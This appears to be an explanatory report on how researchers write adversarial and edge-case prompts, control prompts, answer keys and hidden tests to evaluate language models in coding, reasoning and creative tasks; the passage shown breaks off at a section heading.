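# Writing adversarial and edge-case prompts to test language models in coding, reasoning and creative work

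## What adversarial and edge-case prompts are and what they are used for

A prompt is the text a person gives to a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce replies. Most prompts ask for something the person needs, but people write adversarial and edge-case prompts to find out where a model goes wrong in programming, reasoning or creative work. Researchers use them to study models, and developers use them to test and train models.

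In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. If the riddle is edited so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing left to explain, but a model may still look for a trick and bring in the horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 30 such pairs, ten times each. The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly, but only 50.7% of the edited ones. A hundred human participants, given six items each, did better on the edited riddles (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%). The models date from early 2026 or before and ran without extended reasoning, which many of them support, so newer models or other settings might well show a smaller gap.

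This experiment illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. A *test prompt* is an input plus a way to decide whether the answer is acceptable. The *target model* is the model whose failures the writer is looking for. The *grader* is whatever decides if an answer passes. Here it was another language model, which compared each response with an *answer key*, a list of accepted answers. A person separately marked 240 of the responses as a check. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per item, but they added others after finding that some genuine riddles had sensible literal answers and some edited ones had inventive answers that worked. A *failure type* is a group of failures that seem to share a cause, such as inventive readings of a plain question, which accounted for 90.8% of the models' errors on the edited riddles. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test prompts with a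 common scoring method, which people use to compare models.

A *control prompt* is a minimally edited version of a test prompt that removes the suspected difficulty. In February 2026 a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even "drive" is ambiguous evidence, because a model might favour driving as the safe answer. The paper therefore adds a control prompt, which asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. Across 100 such pairs, the model Claude Opus 4.6 took the hidden condition into account practically every time it applied, but on 18% of trials it also behaved as if the condition applied when it did not.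 It ranked first of ten models when scored without the controls and fourth when scored with them.

### Adversarial prompts, edge cases and harmful requests

An adversarial prompt is a valid prompt that someone wrote or selected because they expect a model to fail on it or have already seen one fail. An edge-case prompt sits at the limit of what a task allows. For a function that averages a list of numbers, the edge case is an empty list. For a story, it might be a fifty-word limit combined with six named characters.

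A prompt is adversarial in relation to some model, whereas an edge case is defined by its position at the limits of the task. A writer can therefore draw up edge cases from the task description alone, and they remain edge cases even if every model passes them. The edited riddle is adversarial but not an edge case, since arriving on Sunday and leaving on Monday is ordinary. Many prompts are both, because programmers and models tend to make mistakes at the limits of a task.

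The word "valid" in the definition also matters, because if the answer key is wrong or the question has no defensible answer, every model will fail and nobody will learn anything about them.

"Adversarial" also describes prompts used in red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards, often to make it produce something harmful. Refusing those prompts is often right, but the prompts covered in this report make legitimate requests, so a refusal would normally count as a failure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, makes a similar distinction in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance deals largely with capability evaluations, which measure how well a model performs particular tasks, and excludes red-team testing.

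### Three uses

People collect these prompts to find failures, to estimate how often a model fails, and to supply training data. A set of prompts usually can't serve all three purposes, even though a single prompt can.

One clear example may be enough to find a failure. A developer who sees a model recommend walking to the car wash has something to investigate. According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), a simple, intuitive test usually exposes a glaring failure first, and larger systematic evaluations then check how general it is. The car-wash question followed that course. After the original post, an outside evaluation ran it on 53 models and found only five that answered correctly across repeated trials. Li and colleagues then wrote a broader set of 500 prompts. On those with an active hidden condition, 14 models averaged 84.2%, but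 they averaged 61.5% on the unusually hard subset where some object, like the car, has to be present at the destination.

Estimating a failure rate is a different task. A company choosing between two models, or a developer deciding whether to release one, wants to know how often a model will fail on the requests people actually send it.

Training is the third use, and it takes two main forms. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make similar answers more likely. The writer supplies both the prompt and a good answer. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The writer supplies the prompt and the grader. Common variants of reinforcement learning compare several attempts at the same prompt. In these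 variants, a prompt that the model always passes or always fails provides little or no training signal, which is one reason developers want hard prompts that the model can sometimes pass.

### Why found failures do not give a failure rate

Suppose a writer spends an afternoon probing a model and finds ten prompts that it fails. The writer now knows that the failures exist, but not how common they are. Keeping a careful count of the attempts wouldn't have changed that, because the writer was following a hunch in every one.

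A little notation shows what is missing. Let $p(x)$ be the share of real requests that take the form $x$, and $f(x)$ the probability that the model fails on $x$. The failure rate in use is

$$R = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x).$$

A writer looking for failures picks prompts with different frequencies, $q(x)$, favouring those where $f$ is high. The failure rate on the resulting set is $\sum_x q(x)f(x)$. This need not equal $R$, though it will if $q$ matches $p$ or if the model fails about equally often on everything. Otherwise the evaluator has to reweight each prompt by $p(x)/q(x)$, which requires knowing both $p$ and $q$. Nobody knows $q$ when a writer picks prompts by hunch, and reweighting can't account for the kinds of request that the writer never tried.

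If a test set keeps only the prompts that the target model failed, that model scores zero by construction. In the 2022 talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman observes that the same applies to people, since anyone who makes any errors can score 0% on a set of those errors. Bowman recommends adversarial collection for analysing models and gathering training data, but calls it "unfixably broken" as a way to build benchmarks.

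Claude Opus 4.6 performed very differently on two sets of prompts from 2026. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, assembled 1,145 prompts that each hide an impossible premise among distracting numbers, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. They tested candidate prompts on a strong model. Those that it failed and that read naturally could go forward; when it spotted the trap in a natural-sounding candidate, another model rewrote the prompt to hide the trap better. On the finished set, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided the trap 44.5% of the time, and the best of the twelve models managed 54.8%. Li and colleagues had people validate their 100 pairs and froze the texts before any of the tested models answered them. On those pairs, as noted above, Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever missed a hidden condition. The way the prompts were selected explains only part of the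 difference, because Li and colleagues offered a choice between two actions, while Wu and colleagues required the model to object unprompted. Neither result shows how often the model misses such problems in daily use, and Wu and colleagues state that they designed their set to expose weaknesses, not to estimate everyday frequency.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, gives more direct evidence. It compares two ways of forecasting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a new model replaced an old one. One used prompts from real traffic that had previously led a model to misbehave. The other replayed a uniform sample of ordinary conversations, had the new model write the next reply in each, and counted how often it misbehaved. In 13 comparable cases, the real rate changed by a factor of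 at least 1.5. The prompts from past failures predicted the direction of the change in seven of these cases, about as well as chance, while the replayed conversations did so in twelve. The sample is small and concerns disallowed content, not wrong answers. Across all 20 categories tracked for one model, replay did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change.

Evaluators need to search deliberately for very rare failures as well as sample ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plainer account of the same study, reports that the method works only for behaviors that occur at least once in roughly 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has only about a one in ten chance of containing it.

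Decades ago, software testers debated whether to probe a program for defects or run it on the mix of inputs expected in service. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) called the first approach "debug testing" and the second "operational testing". They counted boundary testing, the precursor of the edge-case prompt, as debug testing. Their analysis found neither approach better overall. Debug testing may find more defects if the tester's hunches are right, but it can also lead developers to spend the repair budget on failures that rarely happen.

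Suppose a model fails 2% of ordinary requests and 80% of an unusual kind that makes up one request in ten thousand. A writer who tests the unusual kind will quickly find ten failures, but fixing it completely lowers the overall failure rate only from about 2.008% to about 2.000%. Whether the fix is worthwhile depends on how much damage each failure causes, which Frankl and colleagues deliberately left out of their model.

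*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the questions in the set, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance across the larger population of similar questions. To estimate generalized accuracy, an evaluator has to treat the questions as representative of that population and accept a wider margin of error, so some pairs of models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also lists representative inputs among the conditions for drawing conclusions from safety tests. A set of prompts that a writer picked because a model failed them might represent the population of hard prompts of that kind, but it does not represent what users send.

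### A short history of the practice

The practice is older than today's chat assistants. In the late 2010s, researchers suspected that language systems were scoring well by using shortcuts, and they built challenge sets by hand to test for this. In 2019, for example, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published pairs of sentences whose shared words make one sentence seem to follow from the other when it does not.

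Next came *model-in-the-loop writing*, in which a person sees the target model's answer and revises the prompt until the model fails. Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a 2020 collection of problems about whether one statement follows from another, was written this way, and in 2021 the Dynabench platform offered the method as a web service for several tasks. *Adversarial filtering*, a related method that takes less work, collects the prompts first and keeps only those that one or more models fail. *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022) describes two benefits of working against a live model: a better idea of how good current models are, and training data aimed at their weaknesses.

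Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) took part in the workshop's shared task and, in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe writing 100 questions on Dynabench about short passages. The platform marked 45 as having fooled the model. In ten further cases the model was wrong but the platform marked its answer correct, because the grader accepted any answer that shared enough words with the expected one. For example, it treated a film and "a sequel to" that film as the same answer. They took advantage of this by asking for full answers, since the model was biased towards short ones. They also admitted that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use in real life.

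Romero Diaz and colleagues advised project managers to consider experts for technical passages and crowdworkers for general ones. As models improved, developers came to rely more on paid specialists, including programmers, mathematicians and professional writers, to write prompts that were still difficult and to check the answers.

Models now do much of the prompt writing. Wu and colleagues had experts write the first examples and left most of the expansion, checking and rewriting to models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated system that generates questions and reference answers with software tools, then sorts the target model's failures into clusters. Models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.86. The paper describes this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways. That may be right, but the clustering program also has more failures to divide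 up when a model fails more often.

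## How a suspected weakness becomes a test prompt

The steps for turning a suspected weakness into a test prompt are much the same in programming, reasoning and creative writing. The writer states the weakness, decides what a correct answer would be, and writes the prompt and its control. Someone else checks that the prompt is valid. The writer then runs the prompt several times and, if the model keeps failing, varies the prompt to find out why.

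The suspicion should be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. For example, "the model drops an unusual condition once the rest of the prompt looks familiar" is more useful than "the model is careless," and a writer can test it in coding, reasoning and creative work.

### One suspicion, three pairs of prompts

Deciding on the correct answer early keeps the writer from treating every surprising response as a failure. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases, required the engineers who wrote its tasks to do this. They first submitted a draft with the prompt and a grading plan that listed the checks a solution had to pass. They could not start building until a reviewer approved the draft.

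Reference answers are harder to settle on when they are in prose. For *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), at least two further experts reviewed each reference answer and revised it until all the reviewers agreed that it contained the essentials. The paper acknowledges that a single reference still can't cover every acceptable answer.

Here is the suspicion about unusual conditions in each domain:

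| Domain | Test prompt | Control prompt | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Write a Python function that takes a list of intervals, each a pair (start, end) with start less than end, and merges those that overlap. Return the result sorted by start. Intervals that only touch at an endpoint must stay separate. | Change the last sentence to "Intervals that only touch at an endpoint must be merged too." | Given (1, 3) and (3, 5), the test version returns both unchanged. The control version returns (1, 5). |
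| Reasoning | A snail starts at the bottom of a 10-metre well. Each day it climbs 3 metres, and each night it slides back 2 metres, except on the first night, when it stays where it is. On which day does it reach the top? | Leave out the exception for the first night. | Day 6 for the test prompt, day 8 for the control. |
| Creative | Write a 200-word bedtime story about a young dragon who is afraid of flying. Her friends help her practise every day. She never flies in the story. | Change the last sentence to "She flies in the story." | A reader checks whether the dragon flies. |

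Each test prompt resembles a common exercise, puzzle or plot but includes a condition that the usual version lacks. In the usual versions, the programming exercise merges intervals that touch, the snail puzzle has no exception, and the frightened young dragon ends up flying. A model that ignored the condition would give the usual result, which would be recognisably wrong.

The writer has to make sure that the exception changes the answer. If it applied to the tenth night, the snail would already be out of the well, and the answer would be day 8 whether or not the model accounted for the exception.

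The controls help to interpret the results. A model that gets both snail puzzles wrong may simply be bad at this kind of arithmetic. If a model solves the control but answers "day 8" to the test prompt, the exception probably caused the error. A model that answers "day 6" to the control is seeing a catch that isn't there, as some models did with the edited riddles and the car wash. A strong current model may well pass all six prompts. The suspicion was then wrong, at least for prompts this short.

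### Checking the prompt and the grader

The person who checks a prompt should answer it before seeing the writer's answer. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), separate workers labelled every example without seeing the original label. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether models can detect flaws in machine-learning experiments, adds a step. Reviewers first see a published experiment design beside a copy with an injected flaw and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw is and rate it valid, ambiguous or invalid. A reviewer can therefore miss a flaw and still rate it valid, which is useful when the prompt is supposed to be hard.

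Ambiguity is a common reason for rejecting a prompt. If the dragon's friend carries her across a valley, or she flies in a dream, two careful readers could disagree about whether she has flown, and neither would have learned anything about the model. The instruction "She stays on the ground for the whole story" settles the first case and leaves less doubt about the second.

Better wording can remove a lot of disagreement. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), people judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their agreement on ambiguous pairs was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.67 once the researchers spelled out the intended meaning. When shown the possible readings, people usually accepted all the genuine ones. So it seems worth asking a checker both what the answer is and whether the prompt has a second reasonable reading.

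The prompt can also be fine while the answer key or the grader is wrong. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes a model that correctly refused a request but failed because its wording didn't match the grader's pattern. Another response gave a correct diagnosis but failed because it lacked the section headings the grader expected. Both looked like ordinary failures in the scores, and the researchers found the grading mistakes only by reading the full records. Similarly, if the prompt for the interval task didn't ask for sorted output, a grader that compared the lists item by item would reject correct functions that returned the intervals in another order.

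Before any model attempts a task, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* requires the writer's own solution to score 100% and the unchanged code to score 0%. These checks catch a grader that rejects the writer's solution or passes the unchanged code, but not one that rejects every other correct solution. The writer then runs a frontier model on the task five times and must investigate if every run scores zero, because a broken grader would also produce that result.

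### Does the failure recur?

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single failure may be due to chance. Suppose a model fails each of ten prompts 20% of the time. A writer who tries each prompt once has an 89% chance of seeing at least one failure, but the model will probably pass that prompt on the next attempt. Even five failures in five runs leave some doubt, since a model with a true failure rate of 55% would produce that result about one time in twenty. The control needs the same number of runs for a fair comparison.

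*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very difficult questions, screened submissions by testing them on several leading models. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. According to the paper, models still score slightly above zero on the finished set, partly because their answers vary from run to run.

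In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) found a related problem with three question-answering models. The models had failed every question in the sets that people wrote against them, but copies retrained on the same data from different random starting points got between 10.7% and 19.7% exactly right. Some of the failures were evidently specific to one copy of a model, and running that copy again would not have revealed this.

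### Finding the cause

If the failure recurs, the writer changes one thing at a time. The control has already shown whether the snail's exception matters, but not whether the puzzle's familiarity causes the failure. To test that, the writer could keep the numbers and the exception but replace the snail with a leaking tank that someone tops up each day. If the model makes the same mistake about the tank, it may have trouble with exceptions in general.

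*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a tool that builds this step into the development of language-model applications. A developer marks a bad response and writes a short explanation of what was wrong. The tool then generates a small group of similar cases, which the developer labels to see whether the explanation holds for them too. The cases stay in a growing test set, so the developer can rerun them after each change to the application's instructions.

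Two methods from 2020 shaped how researchers plan such variations. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, which borrows from software testing. A tester draws a grid with abilities as the rows, such as vocabulary, negation or the order of events, and three types of test as the columns:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples that check one behaviour, such as many versions of "I didn't love the food" for a program that judges whether a comment is positive or negative.
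- An *invariance test* makes a change that should leave the answer alone, such as replacing one city with another in a comment about a flight.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, if it moves at all. Adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline shouldn't make the program rate the message more positively.

One commercial program failed 76.4% of the negation examples, 20.8% of the location changes and 34.6% of the tests with added negative phrases. The program is long out of date, but the grid still applies to newer systems, and *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's changes to large language models. The grid also fits the snail puzzle. If a beetle replaces the snail, the answer should still be day 6, and a deeper well should never lead to an earlier day. For the story, changing the dragon's name shouldn't affect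 whether she flies, though the rest of the story may differ.

Invariance and directional tests need no answer key, because the tester only compares the model's answers with each other. This makes them easier to set up, but a model that answers "day 8" to both the snail and beetle versions of the puzzle passes the invariance test even if day 8 is wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether the grid helps people find faults. They gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. On average, the six who worked unaided found 2.2 faults worth fixing, the six given a list of abilities found 5.5, and the six given the list plus templates for generating examples found 6.2. The groups were small and the participants rated the faults themselves, although a new rater gave nearly the same totals. Most of the benefit seems to have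 come from the list, which takes almost no effort to provide. People with the list tested more than seven abilities on average, compared with about three for those without it.

The other method, the *contrast set*, uses changes that should alter the answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to items from ten existing test sets, usually changing the correct answer. For example, changing "once" to "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career reverses the order of two events. Contrast sets can expose a model that ignores relevant details, while invariance tests can expose one that reacts to irrelevant details. The snail puzzle and its control would make a small contrast set, because removing the exception changes the answer from day 6 to day 8.

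Gardner and colleagues gave a model credit for a set only if it answered the original item and every edited version correctly. The share of sets that earn credit is the model's *consistency*. On film reviews, a model scored 93.8% on the original items and 84.2% on the edited ones, and its consistency was 77.8%. On one test of reading and arithmetic, consistency was only 39.0%.

The edited items might have been harder or less clear than the originals. To check, members of the research team who had not written the edits answered items from four of the test sets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on the same sets fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points. The edited items seem to have been somewhat harder for everyone, but not by enough to explain the models' results.

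Most edits took one to three minutes, though edits to grammatical diagrams took about fifteen. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the original test's designers write the edits, because they know which abilities it is supposed to measure. They also point out that contrast sets can reveal a weakness but can't show that a model has none, since nobody can write every relevant edit.

### Writing against a live model

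Gardner and colleagues kept the target model out of the writing process, apart from a few initial trials, so that its quirks wouldn't shape the edits. Model-in-the-loop writing deliberately includes the model. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as finding an example that the model gets wrong and another person gets right. The project needs that other person to check each example, and a pay scheme that makes writers care about the outcome.

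In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a passage and a label, such as "definitely correct". The writer had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would label differently. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model assigned to each label and could tell whether a revision was closer to fooling the model. Writers had five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. When they succeeded, they explained why they thought the model had failed.

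Two other people then checked the example, a third settled any disagreement, and the writer received a bonus only if the example passed this check. The model disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of all examples, but the checkers confirmed only about half of these as model errors (9.52% of all examples). In later rounds, the interface also picked a model at random from a group for each attempt, which made it harder for writers to exploit the quirks of a single model.

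Other projects have rewarded writers differently. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues paid $0.75 for five questions plus $0.15 for each one the model got wrong, so fooling it on all five doubled the fee. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a writer's questions if at least 20% of those checked were faulty. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) offered $2.00 per question plus $1.00 for fooling the model, and collected votes from five people on each question. In *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark about computer architecture, writers tested each question on four models and earned points instead of money, with more points for defeating more models. Administrators then checked the question for missing assumptions.

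If the bonus depends only on the model's answer, prompt writers can easily earn it with an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. Paying only for confirmed failures, as Nie and colleagues did, seems better, although it costs more and delays payment.

Confirming a suspected weakness becomes harder as models improve. Bartolo and colleagues had people write questions to beat three increasingly strong models, and the writers succeeded 59.4%, 47.1% and 44.0% of the time. The researchers counted a question as answerable if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer. The share of answerable questions also fell, from 87.95% to 85.41% and then 82.63%. Some of the rejected questions were probably faulty, but others may have been valid and too hard for the checkers. The researchers acknowledge that their rule could discard those too.

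### What the work cost two teams

Romero Diaz and colleagues also timed their work on the 100 questions for the 2022 workshop. Each question that the platform counted as a success took about 26 minutes for someone working alone, 46 minutes of combined working time for a pair, and about 74 for a group of three. Pairs had the highest success rate, with 19 out of 37 questions, compared with 21 out of 49 for people working alone and 5 out of 14 for groups of three. The writers often disagreed about which questions would fool the model, and they thought these debates slowed them down. They still recommended working in pairs, partly because it was less tedious.

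They also improved with practice. Across four solo sessions, the share of successful questions rose from zero to 44%, then 50%, then 61%. They advised other teams to hold practice sessions and keep a list of strategies that work. Their own list included asking a question as a five-year-old would and asking about something that appears several times in the passage.

The team that finished first started with such a list of linguistic and reasoning difficulties, described in *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022). In pilot tests, they recorded how often each difficulty fooled the model and how many passages it suited, then used the best ones for their official questions. One passage said that a radio show had moved to a theatre in October 1934 and to another venue on June 13, 1936. The team asked where the show was on June 13, 1935. The model named the later venue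 instead of the theatre, apparently because the day and month matched.

Kovatchev and colleagues' questions fooled the model 62% of the time, before the organisers had validated them. They spent five to ten minutes on each passage and had the impression that larger groups did better, because different people had different ideas. Their times aren't directly comparable with the other team's 26 minutes, because they counted the time per passage whether or not they succeeded. Up to about ten people also worked on a question together, so ten minutes could take 100 minutes of labour. Neither team assigned people to groups at random, so their experience doesn't settle how many people should work together.

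### Repeating a successful trick

Both teams looked for strategies that worked and then reused them. That is sensible in a contest that rewards the highest share of failures, but it can produce a narrow set of prompts. Only a few of the strategies that Kovatchev and colleagues tried fooled the model more than half the time, and their official questions concentrated on those. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that writers may fixate on a few of a model's properties. Individual writers' habits narrow the prompts further.

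A writer who fools a model with the snail's exception could write ninety-nine more puzzles about climbing animals and lucky nights. Each might be valid, pass every check and earn a bonus, but together they would document only one type of failure. None of the payment schemes described here pays more for a new type of failure than for another example of an old one. A writer can avoid this repetition by setting a limit in advance, say five successes for each cell of a CheckList grid, and moving to another cell after reaching it, even if the trick still works.

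## Writing coding tasks and the hidden tests that grade them

An edge case in a coding task can go in the request or in the hidden tests. The earlier instruction to keep intervals separate if they only touch is an edge case in the request. The hidden tests are the inputs on which the grader runs the finished program. The model never sees them, so an empty list among them can catch a faulty program even when the request is ordinary.

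Weak hidden tests are harder to notice than unclear requests. Somebody usually investigates when good models fail a task because of its wording, but hardly anyone does when a wrong program passes. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a 2021 collection of programming problems, are wrong.

### Requests that no program can satisfy

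*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tests whether models recognise programming requests they should turn down. Its 270 hand-written request templates cover six programming languages and 24 subcategories. Eight subcategories ask for something theoretically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Twelve involve something plausible that doesn't exist, such as the JavaScript package `express-fastrouter`. The other four include misspelled package names and altered versions of familiar exercises. Many of the requests in these four have a good answer, such as correcting the spelling.

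Each template comes with a one-sentence note explaining the catch. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses using this note and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. A response counted as a *hallucination* if it relied on something nonexistent or claimed to do the impossible, even if the model first warned that the task might not be feasible. Across 17 models, 54% of responses were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The rest were sound answers of other kinds.

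The table shows nine of the models:

| Model | Hallucinations on the 270 requests | Refusals on the 270 requests | Hallucinations on the 91 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 428B | 23% | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 27% | 60% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 29% | 54% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 37% | 48% | 1% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 46% | 36% | 1% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 46% | 39% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 671B | 53% | 31% | 0% |
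| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 68% | 14% | 7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 90% | 3% | 16% |

Each control is a request edited slightly so that a program can satisfy it, for example by naming a real package. The 17 models refused a control only once in 1,547 attempts. A model that did well just by refusing anything odd would have refused many more, so the models' refusals elsewhere seem to reflect some recognition of the problem. MiniMax-M3, the top-ranked model, failed 9% of the controls, while the much smaller gpt-oss 20B failed none. Most of MiniMax-M3's failures were probably missing answers. It used up its output allowance on eight controls while still reasoning, and the benchmark generally counts a missing answer as a hallucination.

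For the theoretical impossibilities, the hallucination rate fell from 84% among models with up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 32% among those with at least 80 billion. For plausible inventions, it fell only from 88% to 61%. Models also did far better when a name looked wrong. They wrote code using 94% of the nonexistent JavaScript packages but accepted only 14% of the misspelled names. A prompt is therefore more likely to expose this failure if the invented name looks ordinary.

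The wording of the request may matter too. Requests for internal documentation produced hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43% for questions from someone learning the language. But each template appeared in only one wording, so this comparison is less reliable.

All 17 models have publicly available weights, and they answered each request once, without looking anything up. The rates may not apply to the strongest closed models, or to coding agents that can check a package registry. Attackers can register names that models make up, so the invented packages may later exist, and anyone reusing the templates should check the registries again first.

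Contradictory demands are one of the 24 subcategories. One request requires a program to acquire two locks (which stop parts of a program from interfering with each other) in the same order everywhere, but also requires two of its threads to acquire them in opposite orders. Some contradictions only arise for certain inputs. For example, the interval task could require that touching intervals stay separate and that no two intervals in the result share an endpoint. An output can satisfy both rules for (1, 3) and (5, 6), but not for (1, 3) and (3, 5). A model could miss the conflict and still write a program that works on most inputs.

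Refusing a request that is merely underspecified is rarely right. If the interval task didn't specify how to handle touching intervals, the hidden tests should leave them out, unless the purpose is to see whether the model asks.

Running the code would expose only about half of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues found. In 47% of them, the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. Another 43% use only real components and would run, but a comment, a name or the explanation is wrong about what the code does, so a person or a model has to read those responses. For tasks that do have a solution, hidden tests can do most of the grading if their author picks the inputs well.

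### Choosing inputs for one small function

Software testers have long used two ideas to choose test inputs. An *equivalence class* is a group of inputs that a program should handle the same way, so one example can stand for the rest. A *boundary value* is an input at the edge of a class or right beside it.

Suppose the interval function receives (1, 3) and a second interval that runs from *s* to 6. It should merge them if *s* is less than 3, because they overlap, and leave them separate otherwise. These are two equivalence classes with a boundary at 3, so the useful values to try are 2, 3 and 4. A program that uses "less than or equal to" where it needs "less than" gives the right result for every value of *s* except 3. A thousand random tests with large numbers could easily miss this error.

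The same reasoning applies to the length and order of the list. Eight inputs cover the main classes:

| Input | What it represents | Correct output | A mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| [] | Empty list | [] | Reading the first interval without checking that there is one |
| [(1, 3)] | Single interval | [(1, 3)] | Forgetting to add the last interval to the result |
| [(1, 3), (4, 6)] | Small gap | [(1, 3), (4, 6)] | Merging neighbours that don't touch |
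| [(1, 3), (3, 6)] | Touching | [(1, 3), (3, 6)] | Using "less than or equal to" |
| [(1, 3), (2, 6)] | Overlapping | [(1, 6)] | Failing to merge |
| [(1, 9), (2, 6)] | One inside the other | [(1, 9)] | Always taking the later interval's end |
| [(4, 6), (1, 3)] | Out of order | [(1, 3), (4, 6)] | Forgetting to sort |
| [(1, 4), (3, 6), (5, 8)] | Chain of overlaps | [(1, 8)] | Merging each interval only once |

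Adding (3, 3) to the tests would be a mistake. The request specifies that each interval's start is less than its end, so a correct program may do anything with that input and could fail the test.

### Generating tests automatically

Early coding benchmarks relied on a few handwritten tests per problem. In 2023 the EvalPlus project found that two of these benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, accepted many wrong programs. According to *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the project created more tests by recombining parts of the existing ones.

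This technique, *mutation*, works well for simple inputs, but on harder problems it often produces inputs that break the problem's rules. Researchers get many harder problems from programming contests, whose platforms show the problems and people's submissions but usually keep the official tests private. An earlier dataset, CodeContests, therefore used mutation to generate the missing tests. Wang and colleagues checked its 1.18 million generated tests and found that only 67.1% obeyed the rules of their problems. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions, partly because some inputs were illegal and partly because the grader accepted only one answer where several were right.

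Wang and colleagues replaced these tests with a pair of model-written programs for each problem. A generator produces inputs, and a validator rejects those that break the problem's rules and reports what was wrong so that the model can repair the generator. They compared the old and new tests on 1.72 million submissions already marked correct or incorrect. The smallest new version has about 25 tests per problem, compared with 101 in the original, but over 80% more problems met the researchers' accuracy threshold.

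Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, use three strategies to generate inputs:

1. **Exhaustive small inputs.** The generator lists every possibility up to some small size. For the interval function, it could produce every list of up to three intervals with whole-number endpoints from 0 to 4. There are only 1,111 such lists, and they include touching, nested and repeated intervals that nobody had to think of.
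2. **Random and extreme inputs.** These include large random cases and values at the limits of what the computer can store. This group also contains inputs that defeat common shortcuts, such as a greedy algorithm, which takes the best-looking option at each step.
3. **Inputs that cause time-outs.** Their structure makes an inefficient program do as much work as possible.

A validator then removes the illegal inputs. To get a reliable validator, AutoCode has a model write 10 legal inputs and 30 almost legal ones, then three candidate validators. It keeps the candidate that best separates the legal inputs from the almost legal ones. The interval (3, 3) would be a good almost legal input.

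The *false pass rate* is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct programs that they reject. On 7,538 problems with human submissions, AutoCode's tests had a false pass rate of 3.7% and a false rejection rate of 14.1%, compared with 12.1% and 25.8% for the tests from He and colleagues. On 720 recent problems, with programs written by models, AutoCode's rates were 1.3% and 1.2%. That trial also used a newer model to write the tests, so we can't tell which change lowered the rates.

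Zhou and colleagues also removed each strategy in turn. The false pass rate rose from 1.3% to 1.7% without the exhaustive inputs, 1.6% without the random and extreme ones, and 1.4% without the time-out inputs. These differences are small, given margins of about 0.2 points, so the strategies evidently catch many of the same incorrect programs.

### Why small tests miss slow programs

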